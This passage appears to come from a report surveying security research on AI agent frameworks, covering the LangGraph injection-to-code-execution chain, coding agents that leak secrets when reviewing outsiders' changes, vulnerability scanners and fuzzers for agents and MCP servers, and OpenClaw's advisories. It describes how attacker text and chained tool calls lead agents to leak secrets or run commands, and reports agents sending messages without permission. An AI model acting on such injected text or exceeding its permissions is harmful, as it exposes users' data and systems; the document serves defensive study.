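The security company Check Point has published more about other makers' frameworks. Its most detailed case is LangGraph, a framework from LangChain for agents that work through many steps and need to save their progress. *From SQLi to RCE* (Porat, 2026) describes three flaws in the part of LangGraph that saves this progress. Two of them together allowed remote code execution.

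An application can retrieve an agent's earlier states from LangGraph and filter them, for example by user. LangGraph's storage component for SQLite databases inserted the names of the filter's fields directly into the database query. An outsider who could choose those names could rewrite the query to return a fake saved state. Because of a second fault, the code that loaded a saved state would run a Python function specified in that state, so the outsider could use the fake state to run commands on the server.

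An attacker needs only an application that passes outside input to the filter. The attack doesn't involve a model, so it requires neither prompt injection nor a mistake by an agent.

The standard remedy for the first fault is to keep outside input separate from the text of the query. For the second, the loader should rebuild only approved types of data. Porat's timeline begins on 19 November 2025, when the researchers reported all three flaws:

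| Flaw | Design fault | First fixed version | Days to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-67644 | SQLite storage inserted filter names into the query | langgraph-checkpoint-sqlite 3.0.1 | 21 |
| CVE-2026-27022 | Redis storage did the same | langgraph-checkpoint-redis 1.0.2 | 93 |
| CVE-2026-28277 | Saved states could specify code to run | langgraph 1.0.10 | 106 |

LangChain fixed the SQLite fault first, and Porat credits the company with responding quickly and breaking the chain. This order made sense because the loading fault is much harder to exploit if an attacker cannot plant a record. Users of Redis, another database, waited longer for a fix. Check Point's version for business readers lists Redis installations among those open to the full chain, and if that is right, they remained exposed until February 2026.

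Many LangGraph users were not at risk, because the chain worked only against self-hosted applications that used SQLite or Redis storage and let users control the filter. LangChain's own hosting service uses PostgreSQL and was not vulnerable. Porat's team did find less serious flaws of the same kind in the PostgreSQL component. The code inserted values such as the maximum number of results into the query, assuming they would be numbers, which Python does not enforce. LangChain fixed these flaws too.

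The damage to those who were exposed could have been severe because, according to Check Point, such a server holds the agent's passwords and keys, all its past conversations and any customer data it has handled. Self-hosted LangGraph has no built-in login, so Check Point recommends putting one in front of it.

The Hacker News (2026) gives a CVSS score of 7.3 for the SQLite fault and 6.8 for the loading fault. Both are well below 9.0, where the "critical" band begins, yet Check Point calls the chain critical. The scores may still be right, because each one rates a single flaw. But a deployer who postponed fixing everything below 9.0 would have left both flaws in place.

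Porat says other researchers independently found both halves of the chain in November and December 2025. Check Point published its account in June 2026, about 14 weeks after the last fix. The delay gave users time to upgrade, but it could not have hidden the flaws from a capable attacker looking in the same place.

The research on LangGraph was part of a larger project. Callahan reports in *Agent Frameworks Fail Security Boundary Test* that Porat and a colleague, Shahar Tal, presented 11 vulnerabilities at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. They had found them in six frameworks: LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen, Microsoft Agent Framework and Google's Agent Development Kit. The flaws were of long-known types, such as unsafe loading of saved data and file paths that lead outside the permitted folder. Google at first declined to call its flaw a bug.

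### Safe steps that leak together

Some coding agents review outsiders' proposed changes to a software project without human supervision. They read the proposal, run commands to examine the code and post what they find on the project's page. Elad Meged, a founding engineer at Novee Security, tested three of these agents, Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex, on their makers' own projects. Novee disclosed his findings in July 2026, and Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* describes them.

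In Anthropic's case, the harness approved a command because it looked safe, then posted its output publicly by default. Neither decision was unreasonable, but together they gave an outsider secrets the workflow used. A workflow like this has all three parts of the lethal trifecta because it reads strangers' text, holds secrets and publishes its results.

The other two agents failed at similar points. Meged used the security configuration that Google's documentation recommended for workflows that handle untrusted input. The harness accepted a restriction in that configuration but did not enforce it when the command ran. In OpenAI's workflow, two stages shared a folder. Witts (2026) explains in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* that an attacker could have the first stage write a file of instructions, which the second stage loaded as trusted even though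 it had more privileges than the first.

According to Meged, the problem is that a harness makes a judgement early, such as "this command only reads data", and later parts of the system rely on it when it no longer holds. The printer assistant could fail in the same way. Suppose one rule lets it read the contracts folder and another lets it write to colleagues. If Maria's address forwards her mail to an outside accountant, the assistant can follow both rules, and pass separate tests of each, but still send the contract out of the firm.

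He recommends checking again at the point of use. Before the harness publishes any output, it should check what the output contains and who will be able to see it, regardless of its earlier decision about the command that produced the output. For teams already running these agents, he suggests tracing everything the agent can write or influence to the next stage that uses it, and checking whether that stage has more access than the first approval accounted for. This takes work, but it doesn't require special tools or carrying out an attack.

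### Patches, redesigns and paying per bug

The three makers responded differently. Anthropic patched each flaw as Meged reported it, and he then found another, for a total of three flaws according to Witts. Meged told Help Net Security that the patches were neither lazy nor inadequate, and that each closed the hole he had reported. But he could also see from each patch where Anthropic now drew the line between safe and unsafe, and so where to look next. In the last round, he could still recover secrets despite the earlier fixes.

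Google rated its flaw 10.0, the maximum CVSS score, and changed Gemini CLI's trust rules for running without a person present. OpenAI split its workflow into separate jobs so that the second no longer inherits the first's folder. Both changes more directly address the cause Meged identified than a patch for one command would.

It is too early to conclude that they worked better, because Help Net Security and Witts describe repeated rounds of testing only for Anthropic. If nobody attacks a defence a second time, no further failures will be recorded. Witts reports that the makers have patched all the vulnerabilities, but eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* cautions that organisations with similar default configurations may still be at risk. A customer who built a two-stage workflow on the old pattern has to split it too.

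Anthropic paid Meged in every round, but he objects that a bug bounty pays for only one specific finding. A company can pay generously several times and treat each case as closed, even when the same researcher keeps breaking the same part of the design. In his view, Google at least named the real problem by calling its advisory an update to the trust model.

Meged thinks Anthropic was right to pay the bounties and doesn't accuse it of bad faith. The bounties may have helped expose the pattern, because they gave him a reason to come back. The problem is counting closed reports as progress. A company could keep paying for individual bugs and also agree to review a part's design after a second or third report against it. Meged himself suggests, more broadly, that the makers discuss this type of failure with each other, since all three had it.

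Novee also has a commercial interest in this criticism. Meged builds agents for automated penetration testing, in which a company hires someone to attack its systems and report the weaknesses. If patches don't stop the problem from recurring, customers have more reason to keep paying for tests. Still, the three successive flaws in Anthropic's workflow are good evidence for his criticism.

### What investigators can see and what they gain

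A maker investigating its own framework can ask the developers what they intended. Microsoft's Semantic Kernel is open source, so an outsider could have noticed that the model was able to call the download function, but only Microsoft could establish that this was an accident. A maker can also fix the fault before anyone else hears of it, whereas Check Point had to wait 106 days for LangChain to finish fixing its framework.

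The same position lets the maker decide when to publish and how to describe who was affected, and outsiders cannot easily tell what it left out. Microsoft's incorrect statement about PyPI may have been an honest mistake, since its researchers inspected the current release and seem to have overlooked the pre-releases. But the error favoured Microsoft, and an outside publication had to correct it.

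Security companies can compare competing products. Microsoft has so far reported on two of its own projects, while Check Point covered six frameworks and Novee three coding agents. Comparing products allowed Meged to see that companies with quite different defences had made the same mistake. But outsiders usually know less than the maker about how customers use a product. Check Point emphasises LangGraph's roughly 46.5 million monthly downloads, but does not estimate in either of its accounts how many applications met the conditions for the attack. Download figures include repeated and automated installations, so they are a poor guide to the number of servers at risk.

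Security companies benefit from publishing mostly by gaining customers. After its account of LangGraph, Check Point advises limiting agents' access and testing for chains of flaws, and with each piece of advice it mentions a Check Point product that does this. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Novee to reveal AI agent & Java flaws at Black Hat* that Novee publicised its Black Hat talks in advance. The incentive probably affects the choice of subject and the tone of the headline more than the technical findings, which other people can check against the source code.

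Microsoft also sells security products, and the AutoJack report recommends more than a dozen Microsoft products and services for detecting or containing such attacks. Before the series began, Microsoft (2026) had used a flaw in LangChain to show what its Defender security product can do. When a framework maker also sells security products, publishing its own flaws makes it look candid and advertises those products.

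Security companies don't always blame the framework, despite their commercial interest in doing so. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied attacks on agents built with CrewAI and AutoGen and concluded that neither framework was inherently vulnerable. It attributed the risk to models that cannot reliably resist prompt injection and to faulty or poorly configured tools. Check Point, however, found vulnerabilities in both frameworks. The two results are compatible because Unit 42's attacks didn't rely on faults in the frameworks' code, so they couldn't show whether such faults exist. Unit 42's advice to secure the tools and their settings is sound, but deployers who follow it fully still need to install the framework's security updates.

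## How do independent researchers look for weaknesses?

Academics and individual researchers can rarely ask a framework's developers what they intended, so they mostly work from public source code. Some look for a security check that protects one route to data but is missing from another. Others follow untrusted data through a program until it reaches an operation that could do harm.

### Consistency auditing

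A consistency audit starts with the security checks a program already has. The auditor lists them, finds every path to the same data, and asks whether each check exists on each path. Suppose the printer assistant has three ways to open a file:

| Path to the file | Requires login | Limits access to the contracts folder | Logs the access |
|---|---|---|---|
| File-search tool | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attachment option in the messaging tool | Yes | No | Yes |
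| Preview page in the browser | No | Yes | No |

Researchers need to explain each "no", because a missing protection may be a flaw or a deliberate choice. The missing folder limit on attachments is clearly a flaw, because the assistant could attach a payroll file that the search tool is not allowed to open. The developers may have left the login off the preview page on purpose if they meant the page only for the owner's computer. This method can find gaps like AutoGen Studio's missing login check.

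Christopher Lusk, a product security engineer at Red Hat, audited nine agent frameworks this way outside his job. His *What I Learned Auditing 9 AI Agent Frameworks* is dated April 2025, almost certainly by mistake. It discusses OpenClaw, which took that name only in early 2026, so April 2026 is more likely.

For each framework, Lusk read the source code, mapped the points where requests enter, and compared the checks at those points with the checks in the engine that carries out the requests. He then sent requests straight to the engine to see what it would accept. He reproduced each finding at least three times and reported it privately to the maintainers.

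Researchers repeatedly found frameworks whose visual editor or form lets users build an agent only from approved parts, but whose underlying engine accepts requests the editor would never produce. Web developers had the same problem about 20 years ago, when they relied on checks in the visitor's browser to protect the server. With agents, a model that has read an attacker's text can also produce a request the editor would not allow.

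Lusk filed 18 advisories. Maintainers accepted and patched six and closed two as intended or disputed. Seven were still in private disclosure when he wrote, and he does not give the status of the other three. The most common fault was server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an attacker makes a server send requests to addresses the attacker cannot reach directly. OpenClaw's maintainers patched three of his findings within hours. LangGraph's maintainers closed one as intended behaviour, and Lusk disagreed at first but came to understand their reasoning.

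Lusk found nothing to report in two frameworks, CrewAI and IronClaw. IronClaw rebuilds OpenClaw's architecture in the programming language Rust, and Lusk credits the language with preventing the faults he had found in the original. That may be partly right, but a team that rebuilds an existing product can also learn from its predecessor's mistakes. The clean results show only that one person, using one method on one version of each framework, found nothing, and Check Point did find flaws in CrewAI.

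A single researcher, who describes himself as fairly new to the field, did all of this work, and he withheld the details of findings still in disclosure. His numbers are weak evidence of how common such flaws are. The method is easier to trust than the totals, because anyone who can read the code can repeat it. But it misses cases where the developers never wrote a check at all, because there is then nothing to compare the other paths with.

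### Taint analysis, step by step

Taint analysis can find weaknesses without starting from an existing check. The analyst marks data from outside the program as tainted, follows it through the code, and looks for an operation where it could do damage. If the data can reach that operation without passing an adequate check, the analyst has probably found a flaw.

A tool that converts web pages into Markdown, a simple text format, is a good example. The printer assistant could use one to read the supplier's price list. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, examine such a tool in the Markdownify MCP server, which had the flaw CVE-2025-5276:

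| What the analyst marks | In this tool |
|---|---|
| Source | The web address in the model's tool call |
| Path | The server reads the address from the call and passes it to a conversion function |
| Check | The server confirms only that the address is not empty |
| Dangerous operation | The server requests whatever is at that address |

A tool that fetches web pages works as intended when the model gives it a news site's address. But the server may also be able to reach pages inside the firm's network, and the tool is vulnerable to server-side request forgery (SSRF) because no check stops the model from supplying one of their addresses.

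A contributor added the missing check, which accepts only ordinary web addresses and refuses those on private networks. A user then pointed out that the new check had inherited weaknesses from another project's code. Taint analysis can show where a check belongs, but someone still has to judge whether it is good enough.

Shi and colleagues collected 53 vulnerabilities in 45 MCP servers from public records and project pages. In 43 of the vulnerabilities, untrusted data reached a dangerous operation. Researchers already had tools to search for this old pattern in ordinary software, but agents make the search harder because, between the data and the operation, a model selects which tool to call and what to pass to it.

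### Four tools that adapt the method to agents

*Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) examines Python code without running it. It recognises the markers that developers use to turn a function into a tool. It treats the function's parameters and the model's output as tainted, traces them, looks for known kinds of check, and reports any path that still reaches a dangerous operation. It also searches MCP configuration files for problems such as access to too many folders.

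AgentFuzz, presented in *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), is a fuzzer, a program that runs software on many varied inputs and watches for bad results. It first analyses the agent's code to list the dangerous operations. A language model then writes ordinary requests that should lead the agent to each one. AgentFuzz measures how close each request came, then changes either its meaning, so that the agent picks the right component, or a value in it, so that the code's conditions are met. It reports a flaw only when a harmless test value reaches the dangerous operation.

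*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) looks for weaknesses that arise when an agent uses several tools in sequence. An agent might search the web for a software fix, download it, save it as a file and run the file. Each step is reasonable on its own, but together they let a stranger's text run as a program. ChainFuzzer starts from tools that contain a dangerous operation and works backwards to tools that could pass data to them, either directly or through a saved file or database record. It then checks whether a real agent will follow the chain.

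*VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) looks for weaknesses in MCP servers. It uses code analysis to find suspicious paths and match each one to the tool that contains it. It then sends a live agent a series of requests, revising them until the test value reaches the targeted operation or the budget runs out.

| Tool | Test set | Real flaws found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Audit | 22 code samples with 42 known flaws | 40 | 6 |
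| AgentFuzz | 20 open-source agents with 828 dangerous operations | 34 | 0 |
| ChainFuzzer | 20 open-source agent projects with 998 tools | 365 | 17 of 200 sampled tool chains were wrong |
| VIPER-MCP, controlled test | 130 vulnerable and 130 safe MCP servers | Flaws in 120 servers | 0 |
| VIPER-MCP, large scan | 39,884 MCP server repositories | 106 | 0, since only confirmed cases count |

Running the agent cuts false alarms. On the same 20 agents, an earlier tool called LLMSmith, which relied on code analysis to find its candidates, reported 10 real flaws and 332 false ones, probably too many for a maintainer to check.

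The figures for missed flaws are less reliable than they look. Liu and colleagues report that AgentFuzz found 97% of flaws, but they counted only flaws that AgentFuzz or LLMSmith had found, which leaves out any that both tools missed. They also reviewed 83 operations that AgentFuzz had cleared and found that one was vulnerable. At that rate, AgentFuzz would have missed about ten among all the operations it cleared, though an estimate from a single case is very rough. The missed flaw took two exchanges to exploit, because the agent stored the harmful text in the first and used it in the second.

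VIPER-MCP's miss rate of 7.7% may also be too low, because 67 of the 130 vulnerable servers in the controlled test were included after VIPER-MCP itself had found their flaws. Sun and colleagues attribute all ten misses to types of flaw that VIPER-MCP does not cover, so the misses presumably fall among the other 63 servers, where the miss rate would be about 16%. The two competing scanners still did far worse, missing 83 and 95 of the 130.

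Agent Audit found four times as many flaws as Semgrep, a general-purpose code scanner, but Zhang and colleagues built the test set themselves. More than half of the flaws in that set were exposed passwords or faulty MCP settings, which can be found without taint analysis. Agent Audit doesn't trace data from one function to another, and it checks languages other than Python only with a simple text search. It would probably miss the Markdownify flaw, because that server is written in TypeScript and passes the address to a second function.

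Agent Audit may also hide real weaknesses because of how it treats checks. It gives a suspicious path inside a tool function a confidence of 0.90, and multiplies this by 0.20 if it finds a recognised check. The result, 0.18, is below the 0.30 threshold, so it hides the finding. One of the recognised checks only confirms a value's type, so a dangerous web address would pass a check for text. Other adjustments may change the score, but a lack of findings does not show that the code is safe.

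ChainFuzzer's total is the hardest to interpret. It tested 13 of the same projects as AgentFuzz and reported 365 flaws to AgentFuzz's 34, but the two totals don't measure the same thing. Some of the difference is real, since 302 of the 365 flaws need more than one tool. But the 365 flaws end at only 199 tools, so many of them must share an endpoint, and one repair there could fix several.

The same approach can find flaws that don't involve injected commands. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* describes a fuzzer that looks for requests that make an agent exhaust its computing resources, and reports 36 flaws that allow this in 16 of the 20 agents tested.

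### Where the 253 vulnerabilities came from

*Researchers Discover 253 Security Vulnerabilities Across 343 AI Agent Tools* (Divya, 2026), published on 13 October, reported flaws in 118 MCP servers. The figures come from *ToFu*, an academic paper that Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues (2026) posted four days earlier. The 118 servers were 43% of the 273 tested, but the sampling does not support extending that rate to MCP servers in general.

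Ananto and colleagues began with 13,875 records in an existing catalogue. They kept Python and JavaScript projects on GitHub with at least ten stars, and removed archived projects and duplicates. That left 1,847 projects, of which 1,404 had at least one tool their software could recognise. They set up 482 of these, and in 273 at least one tool returned a successful result. Many of the others needed a password or an outside service. The 273 are therefore servers that are easy to run alone on a test machine, and servers connected to a company's email or customer records are probably underrepresented.

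ToFu, a fuzzer, sends test values to each tool without going through a model. It uses the tool's description to decide what to test. If the description limits the tool to files in a workspace, ToFu tries a path outside it and checks whether the tool opens the file. A language model selects which of 74 prepared checks apply, but ordinary code determines whether the tool failed.

This produced 508 candidate vulnerabilities. Ananto and colleagues reproduced and reviewed them by hand, rejected 103 (about one in five) as harmless, and merged 152 duplicates, which left 253.

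| Type of flaw | Number |
|---|---|
| Tool returns unsafe text unchanged in its output | 115 |
| Tool reaches files outside the permitted folder | 64 |
| Tool lets a caller forge entries in its log | 58 |
| SSRF | 7 |
| Tool sends out data it should not | 5 |
| Tool lets a caller run operating-system commands | 3 |
| Tool leaves a temporary file behind | 1 |

Forged log entries and unsafe output make up 173 of the 253 findings. They can cause harm, for example if another program displays the output as a web page, but usually less than a tool that runs a stranger's commands. The 64 file-access flaws seem the most important result. Four servers affected the test machine during the experiment, and one deleted files outside its workspace, which is a good reason to run such tests in a sandbox.

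Ananto and colleagues also ran other tools on the 273 servers, and the results differed widely. A code review by Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 119 servers, about as many as ToFu, but only 71 servers were flagged by both. VIPER-MCP confirmed flaws in 11 servers. ToFu found nothing in four of these, and in each of the four, VIPER-MCP's finding involved a tool meant to run code or commands. Sun and colleagues exclude such tools from their own definition of a vulnerability, so these four findings look like false alarms, whereas their controlled test produced none.

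Repeated runs of the same tool can report different candidate flaws. Three runs of ToFu each produced around 430 unreviewed candidates, with totals within about 2% of each other, but only 342 candidates appeared in all three. A baseline that requires a clean scan should specify the tool, its version and settings, and the number of runs.

### Flaws that need a model

Only some of these flaws depend on a language model. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) defines an LLM-in-the-loop vulnerability as one that an attacker can exploit only through a language model. Semantic Kernel's search filter fits this definition, but the LangGraph chain does not because it needed no model.

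Ma and colleagues gathered 2,888 vulnerability records for 230 open-source components used in AI software. Five researchers labelled each record independently and settled their disagreements. They judged 2,772 records unrelated to language models, and the remaining 116 form the LiLCVE dataset. It contains 41 LLM-in-the-loop cases and 75 other vulnerabilities in software built around language models. In 20 of the 41 LLM-in-the-loop cases, the program ran code or an expression that the model had written. Seven involved database queries, and another seven involved the model's choice of tools or arguments. In the last seven, a program displayed or interpreted the model's output unsafely.

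So most published flaws in AI software are ordinary ones. The 41 cases seem more dangerous on average, since 21 have a critical rating. The gap between them and the other 75 is 15.5 percentage points in the paper's abstract but 28.8 in its body, so its size is unclear. The components also come from a bug bounty platform's list, which may favour software where serious flaws are worth money.

The researchers then tested whether AI could repair the flaws, using five repair programs with four models. A repair counted only if it blocked every test attack and kept the software's normal functions working. On average, the programs repaired 25.8% of the 41 LLM-in-the-loop flaws, 10.8 percentage points below the rate for the other 75. The difference was much smaller for the strongest pairing, OpenHands with GPT-5.2-Codex, which repaired 22 of the 41 and 42 of the 75. Newer models would probably do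 better, so the kinds of mistake are more informative than the repair rates.

Failed repairs most often left the software working but still open to attack. In one case, a model could write a database query that created files on the server. The repair program blocked queries containing certain words, including harmless queries that contained the word "attach". The human developers instead set the database to block the action itself, however the query was worded.

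In another case, a chat program displayed unsafe web code from the model. The repair program cleaned the text on the usual path but missed a second path for messages that already had formatting. A consistency audit would have caught this mistake. The developers put the check at the point of display, which every message must pass through.

Shi and colleagues suggest an easier remedy, writing security guidance into the tool's description and having the model review its call before making it. In their tests on 792 malicious prompts, only 0.13% of attacks succeeded. The guidance is worth adding and could protect users while they wait for a patch, but the tool still needs its own check, because the guidance depends on the model following it and the next user may connect a different model. Liu and colleagues found that some developers already rely on instructions to the model where a check in code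 would work, and that these instructions did not reliably prevent exploitation.

### What the code cannot settle

A dangerous path in the code does not prove that a model will send harmful data through it. Agent Audit never runs the agent, and ToFu supplies the arguments itself. Ma and colleagues replay fixed harmful outputs and say they do not examine whether a live model would produce them.

AgentFuzz, ChainFuzzer and VIPER-MCP do run a live model during testing, but their results are specific to the models they used. Sun and colleagues observed that agents often rewrite a suspicious value into a harmless one before passing it to a tool. Results also depend on the model that plans the tests. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the planner, VIPER-MCP triggered flaws in no more than two of the 130 vulnerable servers, because the model mostly refused to help. With GPT-5.4-mini, it triggered flaws in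 88. The servers were equally vulnerable both times, so a failed attempt is weak evidence that a server is safe.

A tool's developer should not delay a repair because of this uncertainty. Ananto and colleagues showed in six agent frameworks that an attacker's text can determine the arguments of a tool call, which supports Microsoft's advice to treat those arguments as hostile. A deployer with 40 open findings has a harder decision. It would help to know which findings the installed model can trigger, but that requires testing the live agent.

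Source code also does not show who is exposed. A repository may have thousands of users or none, and a flawed server may run in a sandbox with nothing worth stealing. As Divya notes, the ToFu study did not confirm exploitation in every affected deployment. The printer assistant's owner would have to inspect the installation to learn whether the flawed tool is switched on, what its account can access, and whether a stranger's email can influence what the model passes to the tool.

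## What do 470 OpenClaw advisories show?

Ma and colleagues' 2,888 vulnerability records averaged about 13 per component, too few to show where any one framework tends to fail. OpenClaw has hundreds of advisories. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Clawdbot, a weekend project that the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025. It became OpenClaw on 29 January 2026, after two days as Moltbot, and within four days it had gained 60,000 stars, GitHub's version of public bookmarks. By late August it had about 388,000, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026).

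People usually talk to an OpenClaw assistant through a messaging app such as WhatsApp or Telegram. An adapter for the app passes each message to the gateway, a central program that checks logins and routes requests. The agent runtime adds saved memory and installed skills to the message, then runs the usual loop of model output and tool calls. Commands run either in a sandboxed container or directly on the user's computer.

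### Where the flaws were

In *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) of Texas A&M University sorted 470 advisories filed between 31 January and 15 April 2026 by the component where the vulnerable operation took place. They also mapped the components to six stages of an attack, from getting hostile content into the system to the final damage. Five stages come from an existing catalogue of attackers' methods. They added the sixth, manipulation of the model's context, because ordinary software has no equivalent.

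| Component | What it does | February set | By 15 April | Share in April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Checks logins and routes requests | 40 | 121 | 25.7% |
| Messaging channels | Connect the agent to messaging apps | 35 | 119 | 25.3% |
| Command policy | Decides which commands may run | 46 | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tool dispatch | Passes the model's tool calls to the tools | 40 | 69 | 14.7% |
| Container | Isolates what the agent runs | 17 | 39 | 8.3% |
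| Plugins and skills | Add abilities written by other people | 7 | 28 | 6.0% |
| Model's context | Holds all the text the model reads | 5 | 11 | 2.3% |
| Others | Host system, model provider, links between agents | 0 | 6 | 1.3% |
| Total | | 190 | 470 | |

The gateway also had the most serious flaws, with 7 critical and 47 high-severity advisories. An attacker who controls it can reach every component it connects. The Hacker News' *ClawJacked Flaw Lets Malicious Sites Hijack Local OpenClaw AI Agents via WebSocket* (2026) describes a gateway flaw caused, like AutoGen Studio's, by misplaced trust in local connections. The gateway did not limit password guesses from the computer it ran on, and it approved new devices connecting from that computer without asking the user. OpenClaw released a fix within 24 hours of learning about the flaw.

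The command policy had the most advisories in February, but the gateway then overtook it, gaining 81 while the command policy gained 31. This shift probably reflects where researchers were looking more than any change in the code. Researchers filed 73 advisories by 16 February, then 150 in the last 12 days of the month, while the maintainers were still merging the first fixes. They filed another 247 by 15 April, as the pace fell from about 12 a day to about 5.

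### Four recurring causes

Suwansathit and colleagues compared the code before and after selected fixes to find out what had gone wrong. Their detailed account still uses counts from the February set, so it is unclear how many of the 280 later advisories have the same causes.

One cause was that OpenClaw's adapters often recognised an approved sender by display name or username, which can be changed. If the printer assistant takes instructions from Maria over a messaging app, on some platforms anyone could pose as her by changing their display name to "Maria". This fault accounted for 13 of the 35 channel advisories in the February set. The fix is to compare only the permanent identifier that the platform assigns to each account.

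The Telegram adapter had an automated test confirming that an approved username was enough to get a message through. After the fix, the same test confirms that the adapter blocks the message. The original test passed because the flaw was in the design, which the code implemented correctly. The maintainers also wrote a repair tool that replaces usernames in existing settings with permanent identifiers, because the fix would otherwise have locked out people the owner had approved.

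A second cause was judging commands by their text. OpenClaw compared each command with a list of approved ones, but the operating system's shell interprets a command before running it, and researchers found several cases where the shell's interpretation differed from OpenClaw's. A longer list of forbidden wording would not solve this. Suwansathit and colleagues recommend refusing any command that the check cannot fully interpret, or passing the program and its arguments to the operating system without a shell.

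OpenClaw also passed its sandbox settings to Docker, the software that runs the containers, without checking them. Docker's defaults provided some isolation, but a bad setting could give the container access to sensitive parts of the host computer. The maintainers fixed this by adding a module that checks the settings before a container starts. The fix added 691 lines and removed 6 because there was almost no existing check to repair.

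The fourth cause, that each adapter, tool and request handler had its own rules for what to trust, helps explain the others. OpenClaw had adapters for 15 messaging platforms, and their developers made the same identity mistake in many of them. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that one shared identity check would have prevented all 13 of those flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Reveal Six New OpenClaw Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the security company Endor Labs reached a similar conclusion in February, after finding several flaws that existed because no layer had validated the data.

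### How moderate flaws become a severe one

Two faults in OpenClaw's gateway and tools were much more serious in combination, because together they gave an attacker who could influence the model a route to remote code execution. The first let a tool call choose which gateway OpenClaw connected to, and OpenClaw sent its access token while connecting. The second let anyone with that token change the list of commands that run without approval.

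The maintainers restricted the connection to addresses the owner had configured and stopped ordinary gateway requests from changing the approval list. Suwansathit and colleagues describe the chain as three advisories of moderate or high severity, but their references list only two, one of which covers two code changes. Either way, anyone who rated each advisory separately would have underestimated the combined danger, as with the LangGraph chain.

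Each assumption was reasonable on its own. A tool may need to connect to a gateway, and an owner needs some way to change the approval list. But no single check covered the whole path from the model's tool call to the command on the host, so OpenClaw could not detect that the steps were unsafe in combination.

Fixing one flaw breaks the attack chains that use it, but attackers can still combine the remaining flaws. Suppose an attack needs three steps and a framework has four different flaws that could serve for each step. Of the 64 possible chains, fixing one flaw removes 16 and leaves 48. Real flaws don't all combine this neatly, but to stop every chain, the maintainers would have to fix all the flaws that could serve for one of the steps.

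OpenClaw's later history supports this concern. The Hacker News' *Researcher Details WhatsApp-to-Host Attack Chain Using Three OpenClaw Flaws* (2026) reported in July that a researcher had combined three more flaws to run code on the host from an outside WhatsApp message. Two were in the filtering of what the host may execute, and one was in the sandbox checks. The maintainers had repaired both areas in February. Version 2026.6.6 fixed all three flaws. The maintainers said the practical impact depended on the owner's configuration and on whether less trusted input could reach the affected code.

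Suwansathit and colleagues propose a shared policy check based on who or what started a request, the requested command, and its parameters. This would address the cause better than another local patch, but it would require a substantial redesign. A mistake in the shared check could also affect every component, so the sandbox and narrow permissions would still matter.

### What users and developers reported

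Advisories mostly cover faults that maintainers accept as theirs. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) examines what users and developers reported in public. The York University researchers collected more than 25,000 posts published on 13 Reddit forums between January and July 2026. Two language models independently classified each post as security-related or not, and the researchers read the 1,218 that both models had selected, keeping 162. They also reviewed 358 GitHub issues with a security label and kept the 180 that described a concrete concern.

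Two people reviewed each item independently, and a third settled any differences. The first two agreed exactly on 95.1% of the Reddit posts and 97.2% of the GitHub issues. They also agreed on 96.8% of 543 safety suggestions taken from Reddit comments. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, ranged from 0.875 to 0.920. These figures are high, but they appear to cover only the items that the York researchers kept, so they do not measure how often reviewers disagreed about the posts they dropped. Suwansathit and colleagues give no agreement figures for their own classification.

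The filtering could also have missed many reports. Akhond and colleagues checked 200 posts that both models had rejected and found no security reports. That result is still compatible with about 1.5% of rejected posts being security reports. If the models rejected 20,000 posts, they could have missed up to 300 reports, nearly twice as many as the study found. Akhond and colleagues sensibly treat their counts as lower bounds.

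They then matched each report to one or more CWE weakness types, which produced 521 weakness instances of 59 types:

| Category | Instances | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Access, such as missing login checks or excessive permissions | 184 | 35.3% |
| Exposure of sensitive information | 96 | 18.4% |
| Injection, including ordinary failures to check input | 87 | 16.7% |
| Unsafe execution, such as untrusted skills and plugins | 61 | 11.7% |
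| Secrets, network, resources and monitoring | 93 | 17.9% |

Akhond and colleagues warn that each of the 521 labels means only that a report contained evidence of that type of weakness. They did not test whether anyone could exploit the weaknesses. Reddit posts had the least technical detail but contributed 329 of the labels, because they received about two each, compared with about one for each GitHub issue.

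The reports are still useful because they include problems that rarely become advisories. One user complained that the agent had sent Discord and Instagram messages without permission, which could have been due to a software flaw, an overly permissive setting or a mistake by the model. Another user's agent got stuck retrying a task overnight and used about two million tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for. An owner would want a baseline to cover both cases, whatever their cause.

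The two studies used different material and categories, but both found that access checks were the largest problem. Reddit users seem to have reached a similar conclusion, since least privilege made up 27% of their suggestions and isolation another 17%.

### Why so few advisories concern the model's context

Only 11 of the 470 advisories concern the model's context, although prompt injection is probably the best-known weakness of agents. The evidence points much more strongly to few such weaknesses counting as advisories than to OpenClaw having few of them.

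OpenClaw's security policy excludes attacks that rely only on prompt injection. A researcher has to show that the attack also got past a policy, login or sandbox boundary. What appears to be an earlier version of the policy excluded prompt injection attacks altogether. A reasonable argument for this rule is that an advisory normally announces a fix, and no OpenClaw update can make a model reliably ignore hostile text. But an owner who reads only the advisories will learn very little about the risk of prompt injection.

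The classification also lowers the number because Suwansathit and colleagues assign each flaw to the component where it occurs. An attack that starts with prompt injection and ends at a faulty gateway check therefore counts as a gateway flaw. Some flaws could be assigned to more than one component. For example, The Hacker News describes a fault that let outsiders write text into OpenClaw's logs, which the agent sometimes reads when troubleshooting. The gateway accepted the text, but the danger came from the model reading it.

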